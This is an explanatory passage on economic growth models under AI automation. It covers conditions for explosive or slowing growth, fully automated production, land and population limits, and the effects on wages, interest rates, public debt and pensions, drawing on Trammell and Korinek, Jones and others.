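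g ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is therefore explosive if ξ/(1−α) is greater than β, and exponential if the two are equal. If ξ/(1−α) is smaller, output follows the formula for regular growth with a damping coefficient of

d = (1 − α)β − ξ

and in the long run it rises in proportion to a power of time, t^(1/d).

Aghion and colleagues published this condition in 2019, but the last step of their proof was wrong. Philip Trammell noticed the error and supplied a correct proof of the same condition. The derivation above follows Trammell and Korinek.

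Suppose that α and ξ are both 1/3 and β is 3. Then ξ/(1−α) is 1/2, which is less than β, so growth slows and output rises in proportion to t^0.6. Growth would speed up only if α passed 8/9. The table shows what happens at other values of α if output growth starts at 2 per cent. It leaves out the temporary burst of investment that a sudden rise in α would cause.

| Capital exponent (α) | Damping coefficient of output | Output after 100 years | Growth rate by then |
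|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.67 | 2.4 times the start | 0.46% |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 3.6 times | 0.86% |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 5.0 times | 1.3% |
| 8/9 | 0 | 7.4 times | 2% |
| 0.95 | −0.18 | 12 times | 3.2% |

Today α is about one third, far below 8/9. Even if α were 0.95, growth would accelerate so slowly that output would take about 270 years to become infinite.

The requirement is less strict if machines do all of the research. With ξ = λ = 1 and β = 3, growth explodes once α passes 2/3. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derived the same condition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They put the threshold at 0.68, using a returns ratio (λ/β) of 0.32. A ratio of 3/5 would lower the threshold to 0.4.

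Aghion and colleagues stressed that a singularity, their term for the explosive case, does not require complete automation. In this version of the model, automating half of the tasks in both production and research would be enough if φ were ½. But a φ of ½ implies a β of only ½, a sixth of the American estimate. The result also holds only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. If the elasticity is below 1, so that tasks are gross complements, the tasks that people still do limit output until machines can do every task.

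### Machines that build machines

Now suppose that machines can do every job. Capital no longer runs short of people to work with, because each new machine can also replace its operator. When the number of machines doubles, output doubles, and so does the number of new machines that the economy can build each year. People's own contribution soon becomes negligible, and output is

Y = A · K

where A is now the yearly output of one unit of capital. If society invests a share s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at

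s · A − δ

A technical note from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gives the same formula, in which the growth rate doesn't fall as the economy gets larger. If nobody has another idea, A stays constant and the economy still grows exponentially, so exponential growth no longer depends on how hard ideas are to find.

But growth need not be fast. The table assumes that society invests 20 per cent of its output and that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year.

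| Yearly output from 100 units of capital | Growth rate without new ideas |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 40 | 3% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 200 | 35% |

The American economy today produces about 40 for every 100 of capital, but it relies heavily on human labor. Machines working without people might produce less, and if they produced less than 25, they could not replace themselves.

How fast an automated economy grows depends on the cost of a machine that can do a worker's job. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that, with software as efficient as the human brain, the computing power would cost about $15,000 per digital worker. In their model, which has no technical progress, output grows by 30 per cent a year if society saves about 20 per cent of it. If a digital worker cost $150,000 instead, the same formula would give 6 per cent before allowing for wear. Their cost estimate covers computing power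 and electricity but not a robot's body, so it is too low for work such as bricklaying and nursing.

If new ideas raise A at a constant rate, the speed at which machines multiply also rises at a constant rate, so growth accelerates without ever becoming infinite. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines also do research, growth becomes hyperbolic for any β. This follows from the condition above, because ξ/(1−α) rises without limit as α approaches 1.

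Suppose that β is 3, machines do all the research, capital initially grows by 10 per cent a year and knowledge by 2.5 per cent, and nothing wears out. By year 20, knowledge has doubled. There are 16 times as many machines and each produces twice as much, so output has risen 32-fold, compared with 7.4-fold if there had been no new ideas. Output becomes infinite in year 40. If β were 9 and knowledge initially grew by 1 per cent a year, this would happen in year 100, so a strongly negative spillover delays the explosion but cannot prevent it.

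Machines might become able to build other machines before they can replace people in the rest of the economy. Capital could then grow rapidly, but the effect on consumption would depend on how well machines and people substitute for each other in making consumer goods. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and capital's exponent in making those goods is 1/3, capital growth of 15 per cent a year raises consumption by 5 per cent a year. If machines and people are gross complements, consumption grows only as fast as labour-augmenting technology. Trammell and Korinek report little sign in the supply chains for robots and computers that machine production has begun to be automated in this way.

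### Why a slowing economy might still get there

Firms need not wait for cheap robots. As an economy accumulates capital, workers become scarce relative to equipment, and at some point even a very expensive substitute for a worker is worth building. In a model that Trammell and Korinek describe, this happens when

capital per worker > cost of a robot × α/(1−α)

With α = 1/3, firms start building robots once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can do any job. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, which is about $420,000 of capital per worker. Firms would therefore already buy such a robot if it cost less than about $850,000.

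If a robot cost $10 million, capital per worker would first have to rise almost 12-fold. That would take about 125 years with steady growth of 2 per cent a year, and about 1,800 years in the slowing economy with α = ξ = 1/3 and β = 3. Output has no ceiling in that economy, so capital per worker would eventually reach the required level. Growth would still not take off immediately, because the robots must also produce enough to replace themselves, but further increases in A would eventually make them productive enough to do so.

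By the same reasoning, Trammell and Korinek expect rapid growth at some point, whatever current data show. They assume that a machine able to do all work is possible at some finite cost and that knowledge keeps rising. A slowdown without a ceiling could therefore last a very long time and still be temporary.

### Before the last task is automated

Production can behave as if it were fully automated while people still do some of it. Suppose machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, people can do all of them, and one machine does as much as one worker. The economy then needs nine machines for every worker to automate all the tasks that machines can do. Until it has them, people still do some of those tasks, and each extra machine frees a person for a task that only people can do. During this time, an extra machine raises output by as much as an extra worker, and capital does not have diminishing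 returns.

This phase could last many years. If an economy starts with one such machine per worker and the number of machines per worker grows by 15 per cent a year, it reaches nine per worker in about 16 years. If machines can do 99 per cent of tasks, the economy needs 99 per worker, which takes 33 years. After that, the remaining human tasks limit output again.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled this race between automation and capital accumulation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can handle steadily more demanding tasks. If the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, perhaps because the human brain has limited computing power, all tasks are automated by a finite date, but if there is no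 limit, some tasks always remain to be automated.

In the "business-as-usual" scenario, task complexity has no limit and output grows at about the pace of the past century. In two AGI scenarios, full automation arrives within 20 years or within 5, and growth becomes about ten times faster, especially in the five-year scenario. The dates come from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so the model can be used to study the effects of rapid automation but not to estimate how likely it is. In a fourth scenario, AI rapidly automates many jobs but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. As capital gradually accumulates, labour becomes scarce again.

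### Land and other fixed factors

Even an economy that can build any number of machines cannot build more land. Suppose that land receives a constant 5 per cent of income, and machines do everything else:

Y = A · K^0.95 · (land)^0.05

Each new machine now has slightly less land to work with, so returns to capital diminish again, and without new ideas output would eventually stop growing. But because land's share is so small, growth slows only gradually. If capital initially produces output worth 40 per cent of its value each year, and saving and wear are as before, output rises almost 11-fold in a century without any new ideas, while its growth rate falls only from 2.9 to 2.0 per cent.

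New ideas raise output much more in this economy than they do today. A 1 per cent rise in A eventually supports 20 per cent more output, compared with 1.5 per cent more today, when capital's share is one third. If A kept growing by 1.33 per cent a year, which is consistent with today's 2 per cent growth in output, long-run growth would be about 27 per cent a year. This is why Trammell and Korinek call the land constraint a technicality when land's share is close to zero.

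The long run could be far off, though. With the same starting values, output growth begins at about 4 per cent, passes 10 per cent after 55 years and reaches 20 per cent only after nearly 150. Growth would pick up much sooner if the new machines were far more productive than today's capital.

So far we have assumed that A grows at a constant rate. If machines help to find ideas, the same condition for an explosion applies, with α at most 0.95. At α = 0.95 and β = 3, growth explodes if ξ is above 0.15. Laboratories and equipment already account for about 30 per cent of research spending, so a land share of 5 per cent would probably not prevent an explosion, even if people still did all the thinking in research.

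If a fixed number of people did research without machines, ξ would be zero and growth would slow with a damping coefficient of 0.15. A growth rate of 10 per cent would then take 67 years to halve, and output would rise about 100-fold in that time.

All of this assumes that land's share stays at 5 per cent. If land, minerals or energy are gross complements to machines, their share rises as machines become plentiful, and growth comes to depend on how fast technology can get more out of the same resources. Growth would begin to slow once the resource share passed ξ/β. This threshold is one third if machines do all the research, with λ = 1 and β = 3, and one ninth if ξ is 1/3. In the long run, growth would slow even if production and research were both fully automated, for the same reason as when AI automates only research. Korinek and Suh likewise find that fixed factors can eventually stop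 growth.

Trammell and Korinek do not expect this soon. They put natural resources' share of income below 5 per cent and see no appreciable rise in it, and people use less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. But if energy use rose with output by 30 per cent a year, it would equal that solar energy in just over 30 years, compared with about 175 years at 5 per cent.

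### Arguments for an eventual acceleration

The idea that fully automated production would transform growth predates today's AI. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2001 model by Robin Hanson, in which machines at first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage and later do most jobs. In the model, growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which Hanson put at 40 per cent.

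An input that grows with output also has a historical precedent. Through most of history, more food allowed more people to survive, and more people found more ideas. Michael Kremer used this feedback in 1993 to explain why population growth accelerated over a million years. The feedback ended when families no longer had more children as they got richer, and machines that could replace workers would restore it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because estimates of population and output in the distant past are very uncertain.

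In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about an even chance that widespread automation, followed by "explosive growth", would occur by the end of this century. They meant growth of more than 30 per cent in a year, not growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. They considered nine objections, including regulation, a shortage of land and energy, and people's preference for goods made by people, and concluded that none ruled out explosive growth. They thought regulation could prevent it, but only with lasting cooperation between countries. They also cautioned that the prediction applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

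In Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), long-run growth follows the expansion of computing power, so the supply of chips, electricity and data centres is decisive. Once spending on chips stops rising as a share of output, computing power can outgrow the rest of the economy only if chips keep getting better or cheaper.

In *The Third Great Transition*, Galor (2026) tries to explain why progress in AI has not yet raised productivity growth. In his theory, AI and general technology eventually grow at the same rate, so productivity growth can look stable for a long time. But AI's absolute capability keeps rising until AI can innovate without people. The old growth path then disappears, and the economy moves either to much faster steady growth or to growth that accelerates for ever. Galor compares this change to the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions.

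If he is right, economists can infer little from steady growth today about whether a break is coming. But decades of unchanged growth also don't support his theory, even though they are consistent with it. To test it, economists would need to know how close AI is to innovating on its own, which they can judge better from measurements of what AI can do in research than from GDP figures.

### Whether anyone would buy the output

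*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), argues that demand could hold back growth even if technology did not. Large-scale automation raises the share of output that is invested and lowers the share that is consumed. AI companies might then earn too little from consumers to pay for further innovation. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes how firms that expect a smaller market may decide that automating the next task is not worth the cost. The report's simulations, based on Rungcharoenkitkul's work, divide households into two types that spend different shares of any extra income.

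A higher investment share raises growth in the formula s · A − δ, because firms that build machines are customers too. The consumer market can also grow while consumption's share of output shrinks. If output rises tenfold while consumption falls from 80 to 20 per cent of it, consumers still buy 2.5 times as much as before. Weak demand would stop automation only if innovators depended mainly on sales to consumers and those sales grew too slowly to cover the cost of new ideas.

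That could happen if nearly all the gains went to people who save most of their income. This would be a problem of incentives and distribution, like the limit that short-lived profits place on research. A government could ease it by redistributing income or paying for research, so the argument gives a plausible reason for a stall but does not show that one is inevitable. People might also choose to save less as they grow richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that, with standard preferences, saving cannot fall fast enough to keep growth from accelerating.

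The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) makes the broader criticism that almost all economic studies of AI are about how much more people could produce, and few are about what the extra output would be for.

### The next ten to fifteen years

Moll and Imas accept that an explosion is possible in theory, and they show that a slightly extended textbook model can produce one with parameter values that seem harmless. They expect AI's capabilities to keep rising rapidly. Their baseline of 4 to 5 per cent growth, which they do not offer as a forecast, covers only the next 10 to 15 years, and they make no claim about the economy of 2080 or 2100.

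They recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year, more than twice the usual rate in rich countries. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth starts at 2 per cent and rises gradually, it must later exceed 16.6 per cent to reach the same level by the same date.

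Moll and Imas list five assumptions behind double-digit growth in that period:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods that machines make, instead of on those that still need people or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the gain.
- Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

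They argue that all five assumptions have to hold. The last assumption does not seem strictly necessary, since machines whose output in a year was worth what they cost would give 15 per cent growth without any new ideas. But such machines would be far more productive than today's, and nobody is likely to have them within 15 years without a great deal of research. The first two assumptions seem the most doubtful over so short a period, because the weak links have to be removed before the large gains arrive.

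Economy-wide evidence supports caution about predicting a growth explosion in the near future. Trammell and Korinek refer to tests that William Nordhaus proposed for detecting an approaching explosion. In data up to 2025, capital and labour were still gross complements, growth was not rising, and information technology's share of the capital stock had not risen sharply. Trammell and Korinek add that such data might give very little warning of an explosion that began in research.

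Even economists whose models allow an explosion give a wide range of growth rates for the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, models the American economy from 2026 to 2030 as AI automates more and more cognitive work and displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. Growth reaches 2.4 per cent a year in the "modest" scenario, 5.4 per cent in the "substantial" one and 15.4 per cent in the "extreme" one. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so they do not contradict Moll and Imas, who point out that only the extreme one reaches double digits.

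Slow growth over the next 15 years would not rule out an explosion later. In the land example, growth starts at about 4 per cent, which is within the range that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, and still ends up near 27 per cent. Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. If they lose, growth will have accelerated rapidly and early, but if they win, that will be consistent with almost every path in this section.

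## What a lasting slowdown means for living standards

In an economy whose growth slows for ever, people still get richer every year. Their living standards depend on the level of income, which includes the gains from any early burst of growth, so a slowly growing economy can be richer than a fast-growing one.

### A burst followed by a slowdown

The table compares income per person in three economies, with income starting at 1 in each. In the first, described above, people do the production and AI takes over research, raising research input tenfold overnight. With λ = 1 and β = 3, its growth jumps from 2 to 20 per cent a year and then slows with a damping coefficient of d = 2. The second keeps growing by 2 per cent a year. The third keeps a constant number of human researchers, so its damping coefficient is 3.

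| Year | Burst, then slowdown | Growth rate after the burst | Steady 2% growth | Constant human research staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 4% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 22.5 | 3.2 | 2% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 90 | 6.1 | 0.54% | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 9.0 | 0.25% | 55 | 2.4 |

Growth in the burst economy falls back to 2 per cent after 22.5 years, when its people are twice as rich as those in the steady economy. The steady economy grows faster from then on, but it takes the lead only after about 90 years. The richer economy therefore grows more slowly for three quarters of those 90 years. After 200 years, the steady economy is six times as rich.

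Steady growth is a demanding standard, however, because with β = 3 and human researchers, an economy could keep growing by 2 per cent a year only if its research input grew by 6 per cent a year for ever. If the number of researchers would otherwise have stayed constant, the last column is the fairer comparison, and automation leaves people richer at every date.

### What each generation gains over its parents

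People may care less about annual growth than about whether they live better than their parents did. The next table shows how many points of income each generation gains over the one before, with the percentage gain in brackets. A generation is 30 years, and each economy starts with an income of 100 and growth of 2 per cent a year.

| d | First generation | Second | Fourth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
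| 0 | 82 (82%) | 150 (82%) | 497 (82%) | 18,200 (82%) |
| 0.5 | 69 (69%) | 87 (51%) | 123 (34%) | 231 (17%) |
| 1 | 60 (60%) | 60 (38%) | 60 (21%) | 60 (9%) |
| 2 | 48 (48%) | 36 (24%) | 26 (12%) | 17 (5%) |

The percentage gain falls whenever d is above 0. When d is above 1, the gain in points shrinks too, and by the tenth generation people might hardly notice it.

A burst makes the gains much more uneven between generations. In the economy with the tenfold burst, people living 30 years after it began have 3.6 times their parents' income. The next three generations have incomes 39, 22 and 15 per cent higher than their parents'.

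### From income to well-being

An extra $1,000 a year matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. Its curvature, θ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Suppose people consume a constant share of their income.

If θ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Well-being then has no ceiling on any of these paths, but with d = 2, each doubling of income takes four times as long as the one before.

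If θ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling even when income grows exponentially. At θ = 2, doubling someone's income gives them half of all the well-being that unlimited income could add, and raising it tenfold gives them 90 per cent. This is how the burst economy and the steady one compare after 200 years:

| Measure | Burst, then slowdown | Steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Income relative to the start | 9 | 55 |
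| Doublings of income (θ = 1) | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Share of the greatest possible gain, θ = 2 | 89% | 98% |
| Share of the greatest possible gain, θ = 3 | 98.8% | 99.97% |

A sixfold gap in income is therefore a small gap in well-being if θ is 2 or more. The burst economy also has a long head start, so its total well-being over time, without discounting, stays ahead for about 163 years at θ = 1 and almost 300 years at θ = 2. If we discount future well-being, the burst economy has the higher total over all time if the discount rate is above about 1.4 per cent at θ = 1, or 0.35 per cent at θ = 2.

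Groth and colleagues think that evidence on household behaviour favours a θ above 1. But nobody has observed households with many times today's income, and the value of extra income to them would depend heavily on what they could buy. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas gives the example of artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. People did not buy 40,000 times as much light, because at some point every room is bright enough, but they found new things to want, such as air conditioning and international travel. If future research leads to something as valuable as a much longer life, a formula fitted to today's spending may understate the harm from a slowdown.

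### Interest rates and the distant future

People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save, so lenders have to offer them a high return. The Keynes–Ramsey rule expresses this as

r = ρ + θ · g

where r is the interest rate, ρ the rate at which people discount future well-being and g the growth rate of consumption per person. With ρ at 1 per cent and θ = 2, steady growth of 2 per cent implies an interest rate of 5 per cent. In the burst economy the rate would start at 41 per cent, fall to 9 per cent after ten years and 5 per cent after 22.5, and be close to 2 per cent by year 90. As growth fades, it approaches ρ. If firms adopted the machines gradually, the peak would be lower, but interest rates would still rise and then fall for a long time.

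Governments use a similar rule to decide how much to spend now on projects that benefit people in the distant future, such as preventing climate damage. Groth and colleagues asked what slowing growth implies for such projects but left the question open. The same values of ρ and θ give an answer. The table shows how much it is worth spending today to give people a benefit of $1 million at a later date.

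| Path of income | Benefit in 100 years | Benefit in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% growth | $6,700 | $45 |
| 2% growth now, slowing with d = 2 | $74,000 | $15,000 |
| Tenfold burst starting today, then slowdown | $9,000 | $1,700 |

If growth is about to slow, a benefit a century from now is worth 11 times as much as under steady growth, because the people who receive it will be less rich and will need it more. At the start of a burst, its value is close to that under steady growth, because incomes in 100 years are similar on the two paths. Once growth is back at 2 per cent after the burst, the second row applies. A government that kept its pre-burst discount rate would then spend far too little on long-term projects.

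### Wages

Average income shows how well most people live only if they get a share of it, as they do when people still do the production. Trammell and Korinek expect that automating research alone would probably preserve a positive labour share (the part of total income that goes to workers). If that share stays constant, wages rise as fast as output, and in the burst economy the average wage is 3.2 times its starting level after 22.5 years. Former researchers would have to find other work, and some might earn less.

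When machines can also do people's jobs in production, wages depend on how good a substitute the machines are. In the earlier example, an economy produces 100 from 100 units of capital and 100 of labour, and workers at first receive half of the output. With an elasticity of substitution ε of 2, ten times as much capital cuts their share to 24 per cent, but the wage doubles because output more than quadruples. With 100 times as much capital, their share is only 9 per cent and the wage is 5.5 times as high.

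The labour share and the wage can therefore move in opposite directions. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has a separate threshold for each. More AI lowers the labour share if its elasticity of substitution with labour is above 1, but it lowers the wage only if the elasticity is above 1/α. With α = 1/3, any elasticity between 1 and 3 gives a higher wage and a lower share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that a falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Autor and Kausik expect further automation to raise wages in all 12 industrialised countries they studied, but this prediction is based on a period when machines could do only some of people's work.

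If machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages cannot rise above the cost of using a machine. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that wages would converge to the cost of the computing power that can replace a worker, and labour's share of GDP would fall to zero. Suppose a machine that can do any job costs $150,000, its owner needs a return of 10 per cent a year, and 5 per cent of it wears out each year. Using it costs $22,500 a year, so a worker who does the same job can earn no more than that. If the machine's price falls to $15,000, the limit falls to $2,250 a year.

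Wages can fall even in jobs that machines cannot do. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which one sector uses only robots and the other uses people and equipment. As robots improve, owners move capital into the robot sector, which leaves workers with less equipment. If capital's exponent in the human sector is 1/3, wages fall when that sector's technology improves less than half as fast as the robots do.

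A shortage of land makes wages less likely to rise. If land receives 5 per cent of income and all progress goes into better machines, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour (ε) is below 20. If land receives 20 per cent, ε has to be below 5.

People might keep some essential jobs for a long time, however. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks people find easy, such as seeing and moving, often need far more computation than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this observation to Restrepo's theory. If automating essential physical work takes enough computing power, people continue to do it for a long time and labour keeps a positive share of income. If the supply of computing power has a limit, they may do it for ever. A lasting slowdown in growth would help workers in this respect by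 delaying when machines become cheap enough to replace them.

People without wages could still share in the output if they owned some of the machines. Imas gives an example in which labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 per cent, workers spend 90 per cent of any extra income and owners spend only 20 per cent. GDP then falls by nearly half for lack of buyers. He thinks GDP is unlikely to fall in practice, because that would require owners to want almost nothing new and governments to do nothing. But he stresses that workers could lose a great deal even while GDP grew. He suggests a public investment fund, like Alaska's, to give everyone a stake in capital.

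### Whether slow growth is a sign of success or a danger

In *Fully Grown*, Vollrath (2019) questions whether growth is a good measure of economic success. In an article for LSE Business Review, he attributes most of the recent American slowdown to demography. The baby boomers were numerous and well educated, and their entry into the workforce raised annual growth by about 1.25 percentage points in 1990, compared with just after the Second World War. The boost disappeared as they retired and smaller generations followed. Families had become smaller because women had gained access to higher education, more professions and contraception.

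A shift in spending from goods to services accounted for another 0.2 to 0.25 percentage points of the slowdown. Factories became so efficient that people could afford more goods and still spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and travel. Productivity rises more slowly in services because using less labour can make the service itself worse, as when a restaurant halves its staff, while a laptop made with half the labour is still the same laptop. Vollrath points out that nobody would want to destroy half of a country's goods or take away women's rights, though either could speed up growth.

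A slowdown caused by a negative spillover is also a result of success, since ideas get harder to find only because people have already found so many. But in Vollrath's cases, parents chose smaller families and consumers chose services, so they got something they wanted in exchange for growth, whereas nobody chose to make ideas harder to find. His argument shows that a society can grow slowly without having made a mistake, but not that slow growth is harmless.

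Friedman (2006), in the lecture *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, argues that societies tend to become more tolerant, more generous to the poor and more democratic when most people's living standards are rising. When living standards stagnate, societies tend to go backwards in these respects, however rich they are. Equitable Growth compares society in his account to a bicycle, which is stable only while its wheels keep turning.

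His explanation is that people judge their living standards by comparing them with their own or their family's past and with those of the people around them. He assumes that doing well on either comparison makes the other less important. Everyone can do well on the first comparison at once, but not on the second. Without growth, people care more about their rank and are more likely to resist anything that helps others move up.

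Friedman supports this with history, especially changes in American attitudes to immigrants, which he links to periods of prosperity and stagnation over 150 years. He admits that the economy does not explain every change. A reviewer of his book, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, wrote in the *Journal of Markets & Morality* (2006) that the evidence was considerable but "not all of it convincing".

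More recent surveys support part of the explanation. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked 20,400 Americans whether one group's gains tend to come at the expense of another. Those whose families had moved up the income ranking were less likely to think so. In data from 72 countries, people who had experienced more economic growth in their first 20 years were also less likely to think so, after allowing for when and where they were born.

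The political consequences only partly match Friedman's theory. Americans who think in zero-sum terms are more likely to want to restrict immigration, as he would predict, but they are also more likely to support affirmative action and redistribution to the poor. Slow growth might therefore make people less welcoming to immigrants without making them less generous to the poor. These findings are correlations, and none of the data come from a rich country that has grown very slowly for generations.

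Friedman's theory does not specify how much progress people need to feel that they are getting ahead. With d = 2, the fourth generation still lives 12 per cent better than its parents, but a small rise in inequality could cancel that gain. If a typical household's share of total income fell by a tenth over those 30 years, it would be only 1 per cent better off than the previous generation. With steady growth of 2 per cent, the same fall would still leave it 64 per cent better off. As growth slows, whether most people see any progress therefore depends more on how income is distributed.

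Friedman also argues that governments should promote more growth than markets would deliver, because nobody considers growth's benefits for tolerance and democracy when deciding how much to save or invest. If β is above 0, a government can follow this advice only for a time, because extra research raises the level of income permanently but the growth rate only temporarily.

### Public debt and pensions

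Growth makes a government's debt smaller relative to the economy, and interest makes it larger. To keep debt constant as a share of GDP, the government needs a budget surplus, before interest, of

(r − g) × debt as a share of GDP

Suppose that debt equals 100 per cent of GDP and population is constant. In the steady economy, the interest rate r is 5 per cent and the growth rate g is 2 per cent, so the surplus has to be 3 per cent of GDP. If growth slows to 0.5 per cent and r follows the Keynes–Ramsey rule, r falls to 2 per cent and the surplus has to be only 1.5 per cent. When θ is above 1, a slowdown that lenders foresee reduces the required surplus, because interest rates fall by more than growth does.

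An unexpected slowdown costs a government more than an expected one. A government with debt equal to GDP, borrowed for several decades at 5 per cent when lenders expected growth of 2 per cent, would need a surplus before interest of 4.5 per cent of GDP to keep its debt ratio steady if growth fell to 0.5 per cent. Many governments also borrow at rates below the growth rate, which lets them run a deficit before interest without raising the debt ratio. If the interest rate stays at 1 per cent while growth falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent, a government that could run such a deficit of 1 per cent of GDP would instead need a surplus of 0.5 per cent.

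A burst of growth would at first help a government with long-term debt at a fixed 3 per cent interest rate. If it borrowed only to pay interest, its debt would fall from 100 per cent of GDP to 62 per cent after 22.5 years, instead of rising to 125 per cent as it would under steady growth. But it could get into trouble later if it had made promises during the burst that assumed growth of 10 or 20 per cent was normal.

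Pensions are promises of this kind. In a pay-as-you-go system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Suppose there are three workers for each pensioner, pensions start at half the average wage and then rise only with prices, and the average pensioner retired ten years ago. Workers then pay about 14 per cent of their wages if wages grow by 2 per cent a year, and 16 per cent if they grow by 0.5 per cent. If pensions rise with wages instead, workers pay about 17 per cent however fast wages grow. With only two workers per pensioner, they would pay 25 per cent, so ageing raises the burden on workers much more than slow growth does.

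Saving in a pension fund does not avoid the problem. A dollar invested for 35 years becomes $5.75 at an interest rate of 5 per cent, but only $2 at 2 per cent. In a slowing economy, people have to save more or work longer to get the same pension relative to their wages, even though that pension buys more than their grandparents' did.

### When the population shrinks

All of this assumes a constant population, which requires slightly more than two children per woman. Women in high-income countries have 1.7 on average, according to the United Nations' 2019 projections cited in *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022). The paper examines what happens to growth if the world's population eventually shrinks, in an economy where people find ideas in the course of their work.

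If population falls at a rate η, knowledge approaches a ceiling of

A* = A0 · (1 + β·g0/(λ·η))^(1/β)

where A0 and g0 are its initial level and growth rate. Each year fewer people look for ideas that are harder to find, and the two effects together bring growth down fast enough for the total gain to be finite. With growth of 1 per cent at the start and a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year, income per person ends up 60 to 90 per cent above its present level for β between 3 and 2. Even in a fully endogenous model, where ideas don't get harder to find, it stops at 2.7 times today's level.

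Jones reports that half of the rise takes 85 to 133 years, or around 250 in the fully endogenous case. Those times match his formula if population falls by 0.5 per cent a year. If it falls by 1 per cent a year, the rate he uses for the ceilings, the formula gives about 49 to 73 years, or 97 in the fully endogenous case.

Income has no ceiling if population is constant but does have one if population keeps shrinking, though the two paths look alike for a long time. With β = 3, λ = 1 and initial growth of 1 per cent a year, income after a century is 1.59 times its initial level if population is constant and 1.42 times if it shrinks by 1 per cent a year. Income never exceeds 1.59 times its initial level with the shrinking population, but it reaches 3.1 times its initial level after 1,000 years with the constant one.

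The difference in the number of people appears much sooner. A population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year falls to 37 per cent of its original size after a century and to less than 1 per cent after 500 years. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet". More capital per person would not prevent this outcome, because machines and buildings wear out by 3 to 5 per cent a year, faster than the population is likely to fall.

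Jones also lets a social planner choose how many children people have. If the planner takes over early enough, population and living standards can both grow for ever. If society waits too long, even the planner's best choice leads to the Empty Planet. Automating research alone would raise the ceiling on income but not remove it.
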